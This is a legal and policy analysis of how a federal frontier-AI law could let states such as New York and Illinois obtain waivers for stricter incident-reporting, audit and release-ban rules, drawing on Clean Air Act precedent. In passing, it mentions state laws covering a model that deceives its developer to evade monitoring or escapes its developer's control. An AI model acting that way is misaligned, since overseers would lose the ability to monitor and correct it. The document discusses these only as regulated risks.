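> (B) the State does not need its requirements to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions; or
>
> (C) developers cannot comply in the time allowed, with appropriate consideration of cost, or cannot comply with both the State and the federal requirements.
>
> (3) "Requirements" include duties to report, to publish and to undergo an audit. The federal requirements remain in force.

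Ground (C) sets out what EPA and the courts have taken "consistent with section 202(a)" to mean. Paragraph (3) is new, and it includes a definition because the D.C. Circuit treated California's spark plug schedules as procedures for enforcing a standard. Without a definition, parties would dispute whether reporting deadlines and audits are also enforcement procedures. The paragraph also keeps federal duties in force alongside the state's, as FDA's exemptions do, whereas a car that meets California's standards counts as meeting the federal ones.

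GAAIA is a convenient baseline because its deadlines and audit intervals are public, although *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (ArentFox Schiff) reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from GAAIA. The act would also set national rules for audits and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

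*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a GAAIA sponsor, also cites the Clean Air Act, as an example of federal and state governments enforcing one standard together. Under GAAIA, state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' and auditors' confidential filings, so even without a waiver New York would still get incident reports, though later, and Illinois would still get audits.

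### New York's 72-hour report

New York's deadline is twelve days shorter than GAAIA's, so its duty is stricter on timing. But the two duties don't cover all the same incidents. Only GAAIA's covers the theft of model weights when nobody is injured, and only New York's covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

The federal duty stays in force, so the gaps in New York's rule don't weaken it. Opponents would struggle to show that the state's judgment about protection was arbitrary. The wider definition may even matter more to New York than the twelve days, since GAAIA would never require a report of the deception.

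Developers would also struggle to prove that they can't report in time. In the New York State Senate's published text of the act, the reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more can file an amended report. GAAIA already requires a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, so even without New York's law, a developer needs staff who can recognize and report an incident within a day.

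Deception is probably harder to recognize than a theft, and a developer probably needs more than three days to work out whether a model's behavior shows a materially higher risk. But the 72 hours start only when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, so the investigation can take weeks before that point.

Compliance with the deadline is separable, meaning a developer can meet New York's deadline without changing the model, or who can use it, anywhere else. The developer can report to New York on day three and to CAISI on day fifteen. New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies, so CAISI might also learn of an incident early.

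That leaves ground (B). New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which includes almost any model with customers nationwide. This connects the state to the model but doesn't identify a condition that sets New York apart from a state like Ohio. In its finding on incident reports, the legislature said that authorities need prompt warning of risks to public safety, which is true in every state. New York could argue that its banks are unusual targets for cyberattacks, and it did put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services. But the act addresses weapons and loss of control as much as hacking.

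The burden of proof would help New York, since the Director would have to find that the state does *not* need its rule. But it might not help much, because two EPA administrators reached opposite findings on greenhouse gases from much the same evidence. A Director who disliked the 72-hour deadline could find against New York, as Johnson found against California in 2008.

### Illinois's annual audit

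Illinois's audit rule is mostly weaker than GAAIA's, which requires more frequent, broader audits by licensed auditors. GAAIA's auditors might also have to file supplemental reports when new information or unexpected capabilities cast doubt on an earlier finding, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If the federal law required no audits, like the laws of California and New York, Illinois's rule would be far stricter, so whether a state exceeds the federal standard depends as much on Congress as on the state.

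Illinois goes further than even GAAIA in one respect, because it makes developers publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Under GAAIA, auditors would report to CAISI and to any state attorney general who asked, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no public version in its summary of the draft. Researchers and journalists might therefore be able to read only the Illinois report.

The model clause could still let Illinois keep the whole audit. Under paragraph (1), the state judges its requirements together, so a package that includes a 72-hour deadline could be at least as protective as the federal rules even if the audit added no protection. EPA accepted in 2013 that a California standard may duplicate a federal one. A developer might then undergo three audits a year, the third of which would give CAISI little new information.

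Illinois's own law might still leave developers with duplicate requirements. It lets a federal law substitute for the state act only if both the federal audits and the federal incident reports are adequate, so GAAIA's slower reports could keep Illinois from accepting its stricter audits. The state could fix this by letting officials accept the audits and the incident reports separately.

The doubt about feasibility is whether there will be enough auditors. An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who know the safety of frontier models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says there is roughly a year and a half to build up this expertise before the duty starts in 2028. Under GAAIA, developers would compete for many of the same people, but firms would also have a reason to train more of them. To defeat the waiver, developers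 would need evidence that they had looked for a qualified auditor and couldn't get one in time.

Compliance is separable here too. The auditor reads documents and examines the company's controls, so a developer can satisfy Illinois without retraining a model. An audit may lead a developer to improve its safeguards everywhere, but it would be keeping promises from its own framework, not following terms Illinois wrote. Illinois has an even weaker case than New York on local need, since Bullock describes the companies Illinois would audit as out-of-state.

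### A ban on releasing dangerous models

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate let the attorney general seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

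A state might argue that such a ban needs no waiver because GAAIA leaves rules on deployment to the states. Relying on that argument would be risky, because GAAIA counts deciding that a model is safe enough to release as part of development. If Bullock is right that courts will look at what a state law does, they would probably find the ban preempted.

The ban is stricter than GAAIA, which has no release ban. The comparison would be harder if Congress let the federal government block unsafe models, as the senators negotiating in the summer of 2026 proposed. Suppose federal officials cleared a model and New York's attorney general then sued to stop it. Both would have weighed the same model's risks, and New York's rule would be stricter only in that New York had reached a different conclusion.

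Under ground (C), carmakers can defeat a California standard by proving that nobody can develop the technology in time. An AI developer could likewise try to defeat a ban by proving that nobody yet knows how to make its new model safe enough by the date in the rule. Oddly, this argument would be stronger for more dangerous models. Congress could rule it out by treating a postponed release as compliance, since the developer can keep selling its older models in the meantime. The Director would then have to consider only the cost of the delay, some of which would fall on users in other states.

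The worst problem is separability. A developer could technically comply by blocking users in New York and releasing the model in the other forty-nine states. But this would hardly make New Yorkers safer, because someone in Ohio could still use the model to attack a hospital in Buffalo. The ban protects New York only if it keeps the developer from releasing the model anywhere. By contrast, a cleaner car in Los Angeles reduces smog there, whatever people drive in Ohio.

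The ban might well have that national effect. Its scope clause covered models developed even partly in New York, so a company with engineers there might not avoid the ban by turning away New York customers. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't keep them out of a single state. If California and Illinois adopted similar bans, few companies could ignore the three states. Lawmakers estimate that together they make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois. California and the states that follow its vehicle rules have about the same share of the market for new light vehicles.

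Fu and Phillips-Robins studied how Congress has responded when a single state sets policy for the whole country. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food from 2016, and Congress overrode the law within a month of its taking effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress should step in only if a state's rule is an outlier, is flawed in substance and might become the national standard in practice. A release ban could be an outlier and could become the national standard, but it is much less clear that it would be flawed. Most experts agreed that genetically modified food posed no added risk, while Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that experts disagree about how likely severe harms from frontier AI are.

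The speed with which Congress overruled Vermont's law is also an argument against having a waiver. If Congress can overrule a bad state law in weeks, it could set a federal floor and step in when a state goes too far. But Congress had other reasons to hurry in that case, including bills and ballot measures on labels in about half the states, and it has found AI laws much harder to pass.

### The same rules under the appliance and device tests

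| State rule | Model clause, after section 209(b) | Appliance test | Medical-device test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 72-hour report | Passes unless the Director finds no local need | Fails, because New York's interests aren't unusual | Qualifies as stricter |
| Illinois's annual audit | Can pass as part of a package, with the same doubt about local need | Fails for the same reason | Qualifies only for publication of the report, if GAAIA is the baseline |
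| Release ban | Doubtful on local need and feasibility | Fails, and would also remove a product from the state | Qualifies as stricter, but the agency may refuse |

All three rules would fail the appliance test because each state would have to prove that its interests differ substantially from those of the country generally, and it can't do that by citing a risk that everyone shares. The release ban would also fail the appliance law's test on keeping products available, because the ban's purpose is to remove dangerous models from the market.

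New York's deadline does best under the device test, since a stricter rule can qualify without a showing of local conditions. But FDA can refuse a state that qualifies. An AI agency with that discretion would probably approve a reporting deadline more readily than a release ban, which would be sensible. It could refuse both, and the state would have little basis for challenging the refusal in court.

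The Illinois audit gets different results under the two more generous tests because the model clause includes the words "taken together", which let a weak rule pass if a strong one makes up for it. The device test applies to each requirement separately, so the agency could approve publication of the audit report but refuse the extra audit. Separate review seems better for AI. Congress had a technical reason to let California trade nitrogen oxides against carbon monoxide, because engineers might not be able to meet both limits in one car, but an AI company can report incidents sooner without weakening its audits.

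### Why local need fits catastrophic risk badly

With smog, the cars, the pollution and the victims were all in the same place. The state frontier laws address risks whose causes and victims may be in different states. An engineer might train a model in California, a customer in Texas might misuse it to make a weapon, and the weapon might kill people in Illinois. No state can show that it will be the one harmed, although any of them could be.

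EPA's generous reading of ground (B) wouldn't help a state either. It works for California because smog justifies having a vehicle program at all, and a state AI program has no local hazard to justify it in the same way. AI developers would certainly argue that a state can do without its own AI program, an argument that opponents of California's waivers rarely made about its vehicle program.

California has the best case for being different because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, it is home to many of the leading AI companies. If a model escaped its developer's control during internal use, it might well happen there. But the harm could spread beyond the state, and a test that rewarded states for hosting developers would help the wrong ones, since California has the slowest reporting deadline of the three states and requires no audits.

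The local-need test also works backward for the largest risks, because a state's case for a waiver gets weaker as the possible catastrophe gets bigger. A danger that threatens every city, rather than one port city, doesn't count as local.

A better test might be whether the federal rules leave a gap. The state would identify a risk that the federal rules don't cover, or cover too weakly, and show evidence that its own rule would reduce that risk. It wouldn't have to claim that its residents were in more danger than people in other states. New York could cite the risk that a model deceives its developer, and Illinois could cite the fact that the public can't read a federal audit.

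Whether a state could get a waiver would depend largely on what counts as evidence. If the state had to show past harm, it could get a waiver only after a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues argue that sound policy can also rest on modeling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which researchers try to make a system fail. A clause that listed these would let a state act on a laboratory result. One objection is that a state could find a simulation to support almost any rule. The Director could still reject a badly done study, but would have to say what was wrong with it.

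Another objection is that the federal agency would be judging its own omissions. When Massachusetts challenged FDA's refusal to exempt the state's hearing aid rules from preemption, it lost partly because FDA had already considered the same requirements and left them out. An AI agency could give the same reason for rejecting every application. Congress could reduce the problem by putting the burden of proof on opponents once the state had identified a gap, or by giving the decision to someone other than the official who wrote the federal rule.

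Congress could instead require a state to show that others would learn from its rule. Senator Murphy defended California's exception on that ground in 1967. The AI laws already require some results to be published. New York's office must publish anonymized incident information every year from 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency must do so from 2029. This test suits reporting deadlines and audits, but it suits a release ban poorly because others would have little to study if the ban prevented a catastrophe.

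Or Congress could drop the need test for separable rules. If a developer can comply with New York's deadline without affecting anyone in Ohio, there is little reason to make New York prove that it is special. The gap test could then apply only to rules like the release ban, together with a comparison of the costs and benefits in other states. Some rules would be hard to classify. A rule requiring certain safety tests before release looks separable, but if a model failed the tests, its developer would have to change it for everyone.

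### Which states could apply and how many versions would follow

The model clause lets any state apply for a waiver, while section 209(b) limits which states can. Congress could adopt a similar limit by naming one state or setting a cut-off date.

If the waiver clause named one state, California would be the natural choice, because its law took effect first and most of the developers are there. But New York's deadline and Illinois's audit could then get waivers only if California adopted them first. California earned its place in the Clean Air Act by having the country's oldest and strictest standards, whereas other states already have some AI rules stricter than California's.

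A cut-off at the end of 2026 would admit all three states if it required only an enacted law, but only California if the law had to be in force. It would protect states and companies that have already prepared for existing laws. However, it would penalize states that study an issue before legislating and encourage other states to legislate quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Virginia's legislature considered a licensing system for AI auditors in 2026 and decided to have a commission study the idea first. Under a cut-off, Virginia would lose its chance at a waiver because of that decision.

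Opening the process to all states avoids these problems and the argument that Congress has treated states unequally, but it also increases the number of possible rules. If *n* states have waivers and each writes its own version of a duty, a developer can face *n* + 1 versions, counting the federal one.

| States that may apply | Most versions of one duty if each state writes its own | Most versions if later states must copy the first approved rule |
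|---|---|---|
| One named state | 2 | 2 |
| The three states with frontier laws | 4 | 2 |
| All fifty states | 51 | 2 |

In the 1960s, carmakers feared having to meet fifty-one different standards. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that the industry learned it could cope with two but not more. The copying rule in the Clean Air Act keeps the number at two only because a single state may write its own standards. If three states could write their own, the other forty-seven could copy them without adding more versions, but there could still be up to four standards, including the federal one. To limit the number to two, Congress would have to make the first approved version of each duty the only alternative to the federal version.

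That would have its own drawbacks. States might rush to be first, and if Illinois got its audit rule approved first, a state with a better way of choosing auditors would have to use Illinois's. Congress could let a later version replace the approved one if the Director found it more protective, and give developers time to switch.

"Identical" would also need a sensible definition. New York and Illinois use slightly different words for when the 72 hours start, and Illinois requires the report to go to two offices, while New York requires one. Requiring an exact match would force one state to rewrite its law over differences too small to matter to developers. Requiring the same deadline, starting point and definition of an incident would be enough, and each state could choose where the reports go.

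The table counts versions of a single duty. With three duties and two versions of each, states could adopt 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A developer doesn't need eight compliance programs if one version of each duty is stricter in every respect, because it can follow the stricter version everywhere, for example by reporting everything within 72 hours. The number of combinations becomes a real burden when rules conflict, as they would if one state required a developer to publish an audit finding that another required it to keep confidential.

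The count also leaves out local governments. Cities and counties can apply for FDA's device exemptions, and a similar AI clause could produce far more than fifty-one versions. Illinois has already addressed this within its borders by reserving AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Waiver time and model releases

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Bullock recounts that by June 12, less than two and a half months later, a second model of the same class, Fable 5, had already been available to the public. EPA took about eight times that long (about 19 months) to decide on Advanced Clean Cars II, and nearly three times that long (just under seven months) to decide on the first Advanced Clean Cars program.

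This is one interval at one company, so the ratio is rough, but a longer comparison gives a similar result. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues named Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 among the most capable models. A state that applied for a waiver that month and waited as long as California did would have received a decision in October 2026, half a year after Mythos's hacking abilities changed the debate in Washington.

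How much the delay matters depends on the rule. A 72-hour deadline applies equally to new and old models, so a late waiver delays the rule without making it obsolete. A rule that names particular tests, or a threshold such as 10²⁶ computing operations, can be out of date before the state may enforce it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers allow for changes to both a threshold's value and what it measures. A waiver clause would have to accommodate such changes, perhaps by letting a state update a number without a new application, much as EPA treats some amended California rules as falling within an existing waiver.

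Congress could also set a deadline of, say, 120 days and treat a waiver request as approved if the Director has not decided by then. The public had about two months to comment on Advanced Clean Cars II, and a similar comment period would leave the Director about two months to decide on something as simple as a reporting deadline. That would be too short for a release ban, and automatic approval would be reckless, since a rule with national effects could come into force because an understaffed agency had missed the deadline. Automatic approval should probably apply only to separable rules.

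### Technical expertise and secret evidence

California's air regulator was measuring exhaust before the federal government had a standard, and few people doubted its expertise. State AI offices have no comparable record. Bullock writes that Illinois at its best has a small fraction of the capacity for complicated interstate regulation that the federal government has at its worst. The Illinois act gives state officials no explicit power to make detailed rules for audits, so audits will have to rely on terms such as "demonstrated competence". New York's office does have that power, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

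But part of the federal advantage is still only projected. CAISI's appropriation was $15 million when GAAIA came out, and Congress hasn't provided the $100 million a year in the draft, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Fu and Phillips-Robins considered the American government well behind Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025. New York will charge large frontier developers for its office's running costs, so the office's staffing doesn't depend on the state budget.

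States can also borrow expertise. Before California passed SB 53, Governor Newsom consulted scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, and their advice became the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Illinois leaves the technical work of its audits to the auditors. Outside advice helps a state write a rule, but it is less useful when an official has to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

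The expertise a state needs therefore depends on its rule. A few people can receive incident reports and pass on the urgent ones. To enforce a release ban, New York's attorney general would have to persuade a judge that a model's risk was unreasonable, probably with the developer's scientists arguing that it wasn't. Section 209(b) has no test of a state's competence, and adding one to an AI clause would favor rich states. Such a test might still be worth including for rules that a state can't enforce without evaluating models itself.

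Secret evidence is a harder problem, because the best information on whether a model helps people build weapons or break into networks may be classified. In 2026 the White House called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test new models' cyberattack abilities before release. A state that wanted a stricter security rule might have no access to the results. The Director could refuse the waiver because of evidence the state had never seen and couldn't answer, even though the clause requires a public hearing.

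The events of June 12 suggest how this could go. The Trump administration used export-control powers to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock says that whether this was wise depends on whom one believes about the seriousness of the vulnerability behind the decision. A state can't base a waiver application, or a challenge to a refusal, on a dispute like that.

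Neither New York's deadline nor Illinois's audit depends on classified evidence, though supporters of federal control can fairly conclude that Washington should decide questions that do. A state can require a report within three days if a model helps make a pathogen, without knowing how a model could do that. Both states also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, so their rules shouldn't interfere with military or intelligence work.

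Federal officials might worry more about leaks, because a report sent to several governments is easier to steal or disclose. As a precaution, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and Illinois lets only staff with a specific need to know see reports on internal use. It is unclear whether these offices could keep out a foreign intelligence service, so CAISI could reasonably set security conditions for receiving the most sensitive details.

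For the few rules that do depend on classified evidence, Congress could require the Director to give the state an unclassified summary and show the full evidence to state officials with security clearances, which the federal government already grants to some. A court reviewing the refusal could read the evidence in private. The state would still argue at a disadvantage, but the Director couldn't refuse a waiver merely by saying that the reasons were classified.

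## Protecting an AI waiver from later reversal

A state that meets every test in a waiver clause can still end up without a waiver. The agency may never decide on the request, may refuse it because the administration dislikes the policy, or may grant it and later take it back. Congress can also cancel a waiver that the agency still supports. Careful drafting can do a lot to restrain the agency but much less to restrain Congress.

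### When the agency doesn't decide

Section 209(b) gives EPA no deadline. In 2016 Congress wrote two deadlines into a different waiver scheme when it amended the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals. Section 2617 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code restricts the states in two stages. During the first, known as the "pause", states can't impose new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while EPA evaluates its risks. Once EPA has found the chemical safe or restricted it, states generally can't restrict it to address the risks that EPA considered. A state can ask for an exemption at either stage.

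| | During the pause | After EPA has acted |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's duty | "Shall" exempt a state that qualifies | "May" exempt it, "by rule" |
| What qualifies | A concern based on peer-reviewed science, with no undue burden on interstate commerce and no conflict with federal law; or early action by the state | Compelling conditions and a risk supported by the best available science, with no undue burden or conflict |
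| Deadline | 110 days | 180 days |
| If EPA misses the deadline | Automatic approval ten days later | A lawsuit can force a decision |
| Duration | Until EPA publishes its risk evaluation | No end date in the statute |

A state can get out of the pause without presenting any scientific evidence if it passes a law or proposes a rule early enough. It must do so within 18 months after EPA starts deciding whether the chemical is a priority, and before EPA publishes the scope of its evaluation.

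Automatic approval involves no public comment, and no court can review it. For the other deadline, the Environmental Defense Fund (2016), an advocacy group, explained that a state or anyone else could sue EPA for failing to decide. Such a suit would get the state a decision, but EPA could still deny the waiver.

It isn't clear that any state has used either exemption. EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act*, last updated in May 2025, explains the exemption from the pause but names no state that has applied for one. States may seldom need that exemption, because the pause didn't cover the first ten chemicals that EPA evaluated under the new law. Congress also protected state restrictions from before April 22, 2016, and any action, however recent, under a state law that was in force on August 31, 2003.

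California asked for its first greenhouse-gas waiver on December 21, 2005. Under the 110-day rule, it would have received the waiver on April 20, 2006, if EPA had stayed silent. But EPA held at the time that greenhouse gases weren't air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so it would probably have refused before the deadline. The rule would still have helped California by letting it challenge the refusal in court about twenty months earlier.

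An agency can also avoid a deadline by calling a request incomplete, as the Energy Department did with California's washing-machine petition. Under the chemicals law, the deadline runs from the day the state submits its application. An AI law could add that an application counts as complete unless the Director lists what is missing within two weeks.

For some rules, Congress could remove the wait for a waiver. The chemicals law doesn't preempt a state's "reporting, monitoring, or other information obligation" if federal law doesn't already impose it. With the same exception in an AI law, New York could, without a waiver, require reports about models that deceive their developers, since GAAIA wouldn't require those reports. It would still need a waiver for its 72-hour deadline on incidents that GAAIA covers.

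### When the agency refuses on policy grounds

"Shall grant unless" wording is the usual protection against a refusal on policy grounds, and section 209(b) already had it in 2008. Johnson still refused California's waiver, by reading one of the permitted grounds more strictly than EPA had before. The wording of each ground therefore matters as much as the word "shall". If the test in section 209(b) had been whether California needed "its own program", Johnson would have had little basis for refusing, because he accepted that the state did.

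A closed list goes further by allowing the agency to refuse a waiver only on the listed grounds. The D.C. Circuit had already read section 209(b) this way in 1979, but in 2019 EPA also relied on federal fuel-economy law to withdraw California's waiver. An express limit in the statute would have made that harder, but it wouldn't have settled the matter, because NHTSA separately claimed that the fuel-economy law itself preempted California's standards. Congress would have to say whether an AI waiver also lifts preemption under other federal laws.

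*Loper Bright* (2024) helps a state when the dispute is about what the statute means, because courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. They may still give weight to a reading the agency has held for a long time, which in California's case favors EPA's 1984 approach of judging the state's program as a whole. Once an appeals court has settled the meaning, a new administration can't change the test by going back to the other reading.

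The decision helps much less when the dispute is about facts. Johnson and Jackson each made a backup finding on how unusual California's exposure to climate change was. A court reviewing either finding would still ask only whether it was reasonable, so courts might uphold both.

Congress can also give the agency discretion explicitly, and under *Loper Bright* courts must respect that choice within limits. The chemicals law does this for exemptions after EPA has acted, which depend partly on "the judgment of the Administrator" about the science. If an AI law let the Director refuse any state rule that was unnecessary "in the Director's judgment", a court could do little more than check that the Director had considered the evidence and given reasons.

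When a state challenges a refusal in court and wins, the court may only send the request back to the agency that refused it, as happened with California's request over washing machines in 2009. Congress could provide that a waiver takes effect 60 days after a court overturns a refusal, unless the Director makes a new finding on one of the listed grounds. The Director could use those 60 days to write a stronger refusal, but the state wouldn't wait indefinitely.

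### When the agency withdraws a waiver

Section 209(b) doesn't mention withdrawal, so EPA could take a broad view of its power in 2019 and a narrow one in 2022. An AI law could settle the question with a clause such as this:

> The Director may withdraw a waiver only after finding that facts have changed since the grant and that the State's requirements now fail a test in this section. A new interpretation of this section is not a changed fact. Before proposing a withdrawal, the Director shall give the State written reasons and 180 days to correct the problem. A withdrawal takes effect two years after the final decision.

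This would have blocked the 2019 withdrawal, in which EPA mainly changed its reading of the law. Even if EPA had found new facts, the two-year wait would have kept California's waiver in force until September 2021, eight months into Biden's presidency. Biden's EPA opened its reconsideration in April 2021 and finished in March 2022, so it would have had to finish about six months sooner to prevent any gap.

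Allowing a waiver to be withdrawn only if the facts have changed falls between the appliance law, which allows withdrawal only after the federal standard changes, and FDA's power to revoke an exemption on public-health grounds. The appliance law's limit seems too strict for AI, because a state rule might turn out to do harm while the federal rule stayed the same.

If Congress says nothing about withdrawal, a state has to rely on the APA's protection for license holders. According to Howell's opinion in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, that protection has exceptions for willful violations and cases in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". An administration could easily say that public safety required ending an AI waiver. EPA's lawyers also told Howell that letting the state send a letter to the official in charge could meet the APA's notice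 requirement. A fixed period in the AI law would protect the state better, perhaps with a narrow exception for emergencies.

The two-year wait is meant to protect those who have relied on the waiver. Developers would lose little if a 72-hour reporting deadline ended without notice. But firms that had hired staff to carry out Illinois's audits could lose much of their investment, and states that had copied the rule would need time to replace it.

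A Director could easily find changed facts in AI because developers release new models every few months, whereas the mountains that trap smog around Los Angeles don't change. The clause therefore also requires the Director to find that the state's rules now fail one of the original tests. A determined Director might still make that finding, for example by concluding that a new type of model had made audits too expensive.

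An administration can also undermine a waiver without withdrawing it, by refusing to defend it when a company sues. Congress could give the state a right to join any such case and defend the waiver. California joined the litigation over its 2022 waiver, but the Supreme Court's decision on standing shows that joining doesn't guarantee success.

### When Congress cancels a waiver

Making a waiver harder for an agency to withdraw gives the waiver's opponents more reason to go to Congress instead. Holt Edwards of the law firm Bracewell (2026) said in June, before Howell's ruling, that going through Congress "likely puts the EPA on a more solid legal footing" than withdrawing waivers itself.

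An AI law could declare every waiver decision an order, not a rule, and forbid the agency to submit one to Congress under the CRA. Howell had to rely on the APA's general definitions to reach that result for EPA's waivers, and her ruling is on appeal. Shepardson's *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (2026) reports that Thune and other senior Republican senators asked the court in November to reverse it. They said she had interfered with Congress's internal rules "in the face of an express statutory restriction", apparently meaning the CRA's limit on judicial review. To address that argument, the AI law could also state that the limit doesn't prevent a lawsuit against an agency that submits a waiver.

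In 2025 such a clause would have made EPA's submissions plainly illegal, and California could have asked a court to stop them before Congress voted. Delaying a vote can matter. A Senate vote on some of the four waivers in Howell's case had seemed likely in September 2026, but none took place, and by early November the Senate had effectively run out of time, Shepardson reported. Her ruling may have contributed to that delay, though it didn't prevent the December votes against the two shipping authorizations.

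The clause would restrain the agency, but a Senate majority could still decide to treat a waiver as a rule, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedures. In California's case over the 2025 resolutions, the U.S. House of Representatives argued that a court order "overriding congressional decisions that are strictly procedural" would violate both the CRA and the separation of powers. Clearer wording would have made the Senate's 2025 votes more awkward but would not have prevented them.

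No wording can fully protect a waiver from later reversal, because one Congress can't bind the next. The Supreme Court restated in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that a later Congress may repeal an earlier statute, change it or make an exception to it. Even if Congress passed an AI law in 2027 that said no one could ever cancel a waiver, a later Congress could cancel New York's by passing a resolution that the president signed. Only a constitutional amendment could prevent that.

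The clause can still make cancellation harder in practice. If senators respect it, opponents have to pass an ordinary bill, which a filibuster can block. The Congressional Research Service describes two such bills from 2025. One would have barred waivers that limit sales of new gasoline cars, and the other would have repealed California's waiver authority and voided its existing waivers. Members had introduced similar bills in the previous two Congresses. Section 209(b) is still in force, whereas all three CRA resolutions of 2025 became law.

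A new AI law could limit the damage from a cancellation by exempting waivers from the CRA's ban on reissuing a canceled rule, so that the next administration could grant the same waiver again. The ban comes from the 1996 act, and the resolutions themselves say only that a particular rule has no effect. Congress couldn't easily add a ban to a resolution, because the fast procedure requires set wording. If section 209(b) had contained such an exemption, a future EPA could restore the waiver for Advanced Clean Cars II without having to argue about whether the ban applied, though Congress could then cancel it again by the same procedure.

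### A commissioner or a Commerce official

Congress used to protect regulators from political pressure by creating commissions whose members the president couldn't dismiss at will. The National Constitution Center explains that under the law creating the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, one of the commission's two Democrats, and she sued.

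On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection violates the Constitution. By a vote of six to three, it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's independence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Court treated the Federal Reserve separately in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, but an AI regulator would be much more like the FTC than a central bank.

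The Consumer Product Safety Commission already handles waivers. The U.S. Code lets it exempt state safety standards from preemption after hearing from the public. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had let Trump dismiss members of the commission even before *Slaughter*. The commission also grants its exemptions "by rule", which would make them easier to submit under the CRA than EPA's waivers.

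A commission would still have some advantages over CAISI's director or the Secretary of Commerce. Several people would have to vote, and a member who disagreed could publish reasons that a state might use in court. But the president could leave a commission without enough members to decide anything, which would block every application unless the law approved overdue ones automatically. CAISI's director could act faster and would have staff who already read the incident reports. Since the president can now control either a commission or the director, it hardly seems worth creating a commission just to protect waivers.

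Publishing the staff's technical advice would probably do more to protect a waiver. If the law had required Johnson to publish and respond to the technical advice he reportedly overrode, California would have had better evidence for a lawsuit. An administration could still choose staff who agreed with it, although replacing a team of specialists takes longer than replacing one commissioner.

### The case for easy reversal

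EPA defended the 2025 cancellations by telling the court, "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law," according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025). When it sent four more waivers to Congress, EPA (2026) described itself as "accountable to Congress". Voters choose presidents and members of Congress partly to change policies like these. A waiver that survives every election leaves voters with less control, particularly in states affected by another state's rule.

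The argument is strongest against a waiver granted just before a change of government. EPA approved Advanced Clean Cars II in December 2024, a month after voters elected a president who opposed it. Under the withdrawal clause above, the new administration would have had to allow six months for corrections, complete its proceedings, and then wait two more years. If the proceedings had lasted as long as those of 2018 and 2019, withdrawal would have taken about three years and seven months of a four-year term, which is longer than GAAIA's ban on state laws would last.

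A shorter wait would be fairer for most AI rules, perhaps six months for a reporting deadline and a year for audits. Congress could also let a new administration review waivers granted after Election Day, as long as it applied the original tests and finished within six months.

Entrenchment could also keep a bad state rule in force. For example, developers might have to continue running state-required tests that newer models had made useless. The state legislature could repeal the rule at any time, since a waiver allows the rule but doesn't require it. But legislators may feel little pressure to do so if most of the cost falls on companies and customers outside the state.

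An expiry date would help protect a waiver from later reversal. The waiver could end after four years unless the state showed that its rule still met the tests, and it could stay in force while a renewal request was pending, so that the agency couldn't end it by failing to act. Exemptions from the chemicals pause also expire, when EPA publishes its risk evaluation. A separate expiry date would hardly matter if the federal law itself lasted only three years, as GAAIA's main provisions would.

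Protecting a waiver from an agency is easier to justify than protecting it from Congress. The agency applies tests that Congress wrote, and an official who wants different tests can ask Congress to change them. The objection to Congress's own votes to end waivers in 2025 is mostly about the shortcut it took.

### What a state can fall back on

The carmakers' 2019 agreements with California survived the withdrawal of the state's waiver. According to Howell's opinion, the companies kept to the standards because they had already invested in them and saw demand for electric cars growing. An AI developer might likewise agree to keep reporting incidents to New York within 72 hours, since it would already have the staff and procedures. It would be less likely to keep paying for an audit it considered useless.

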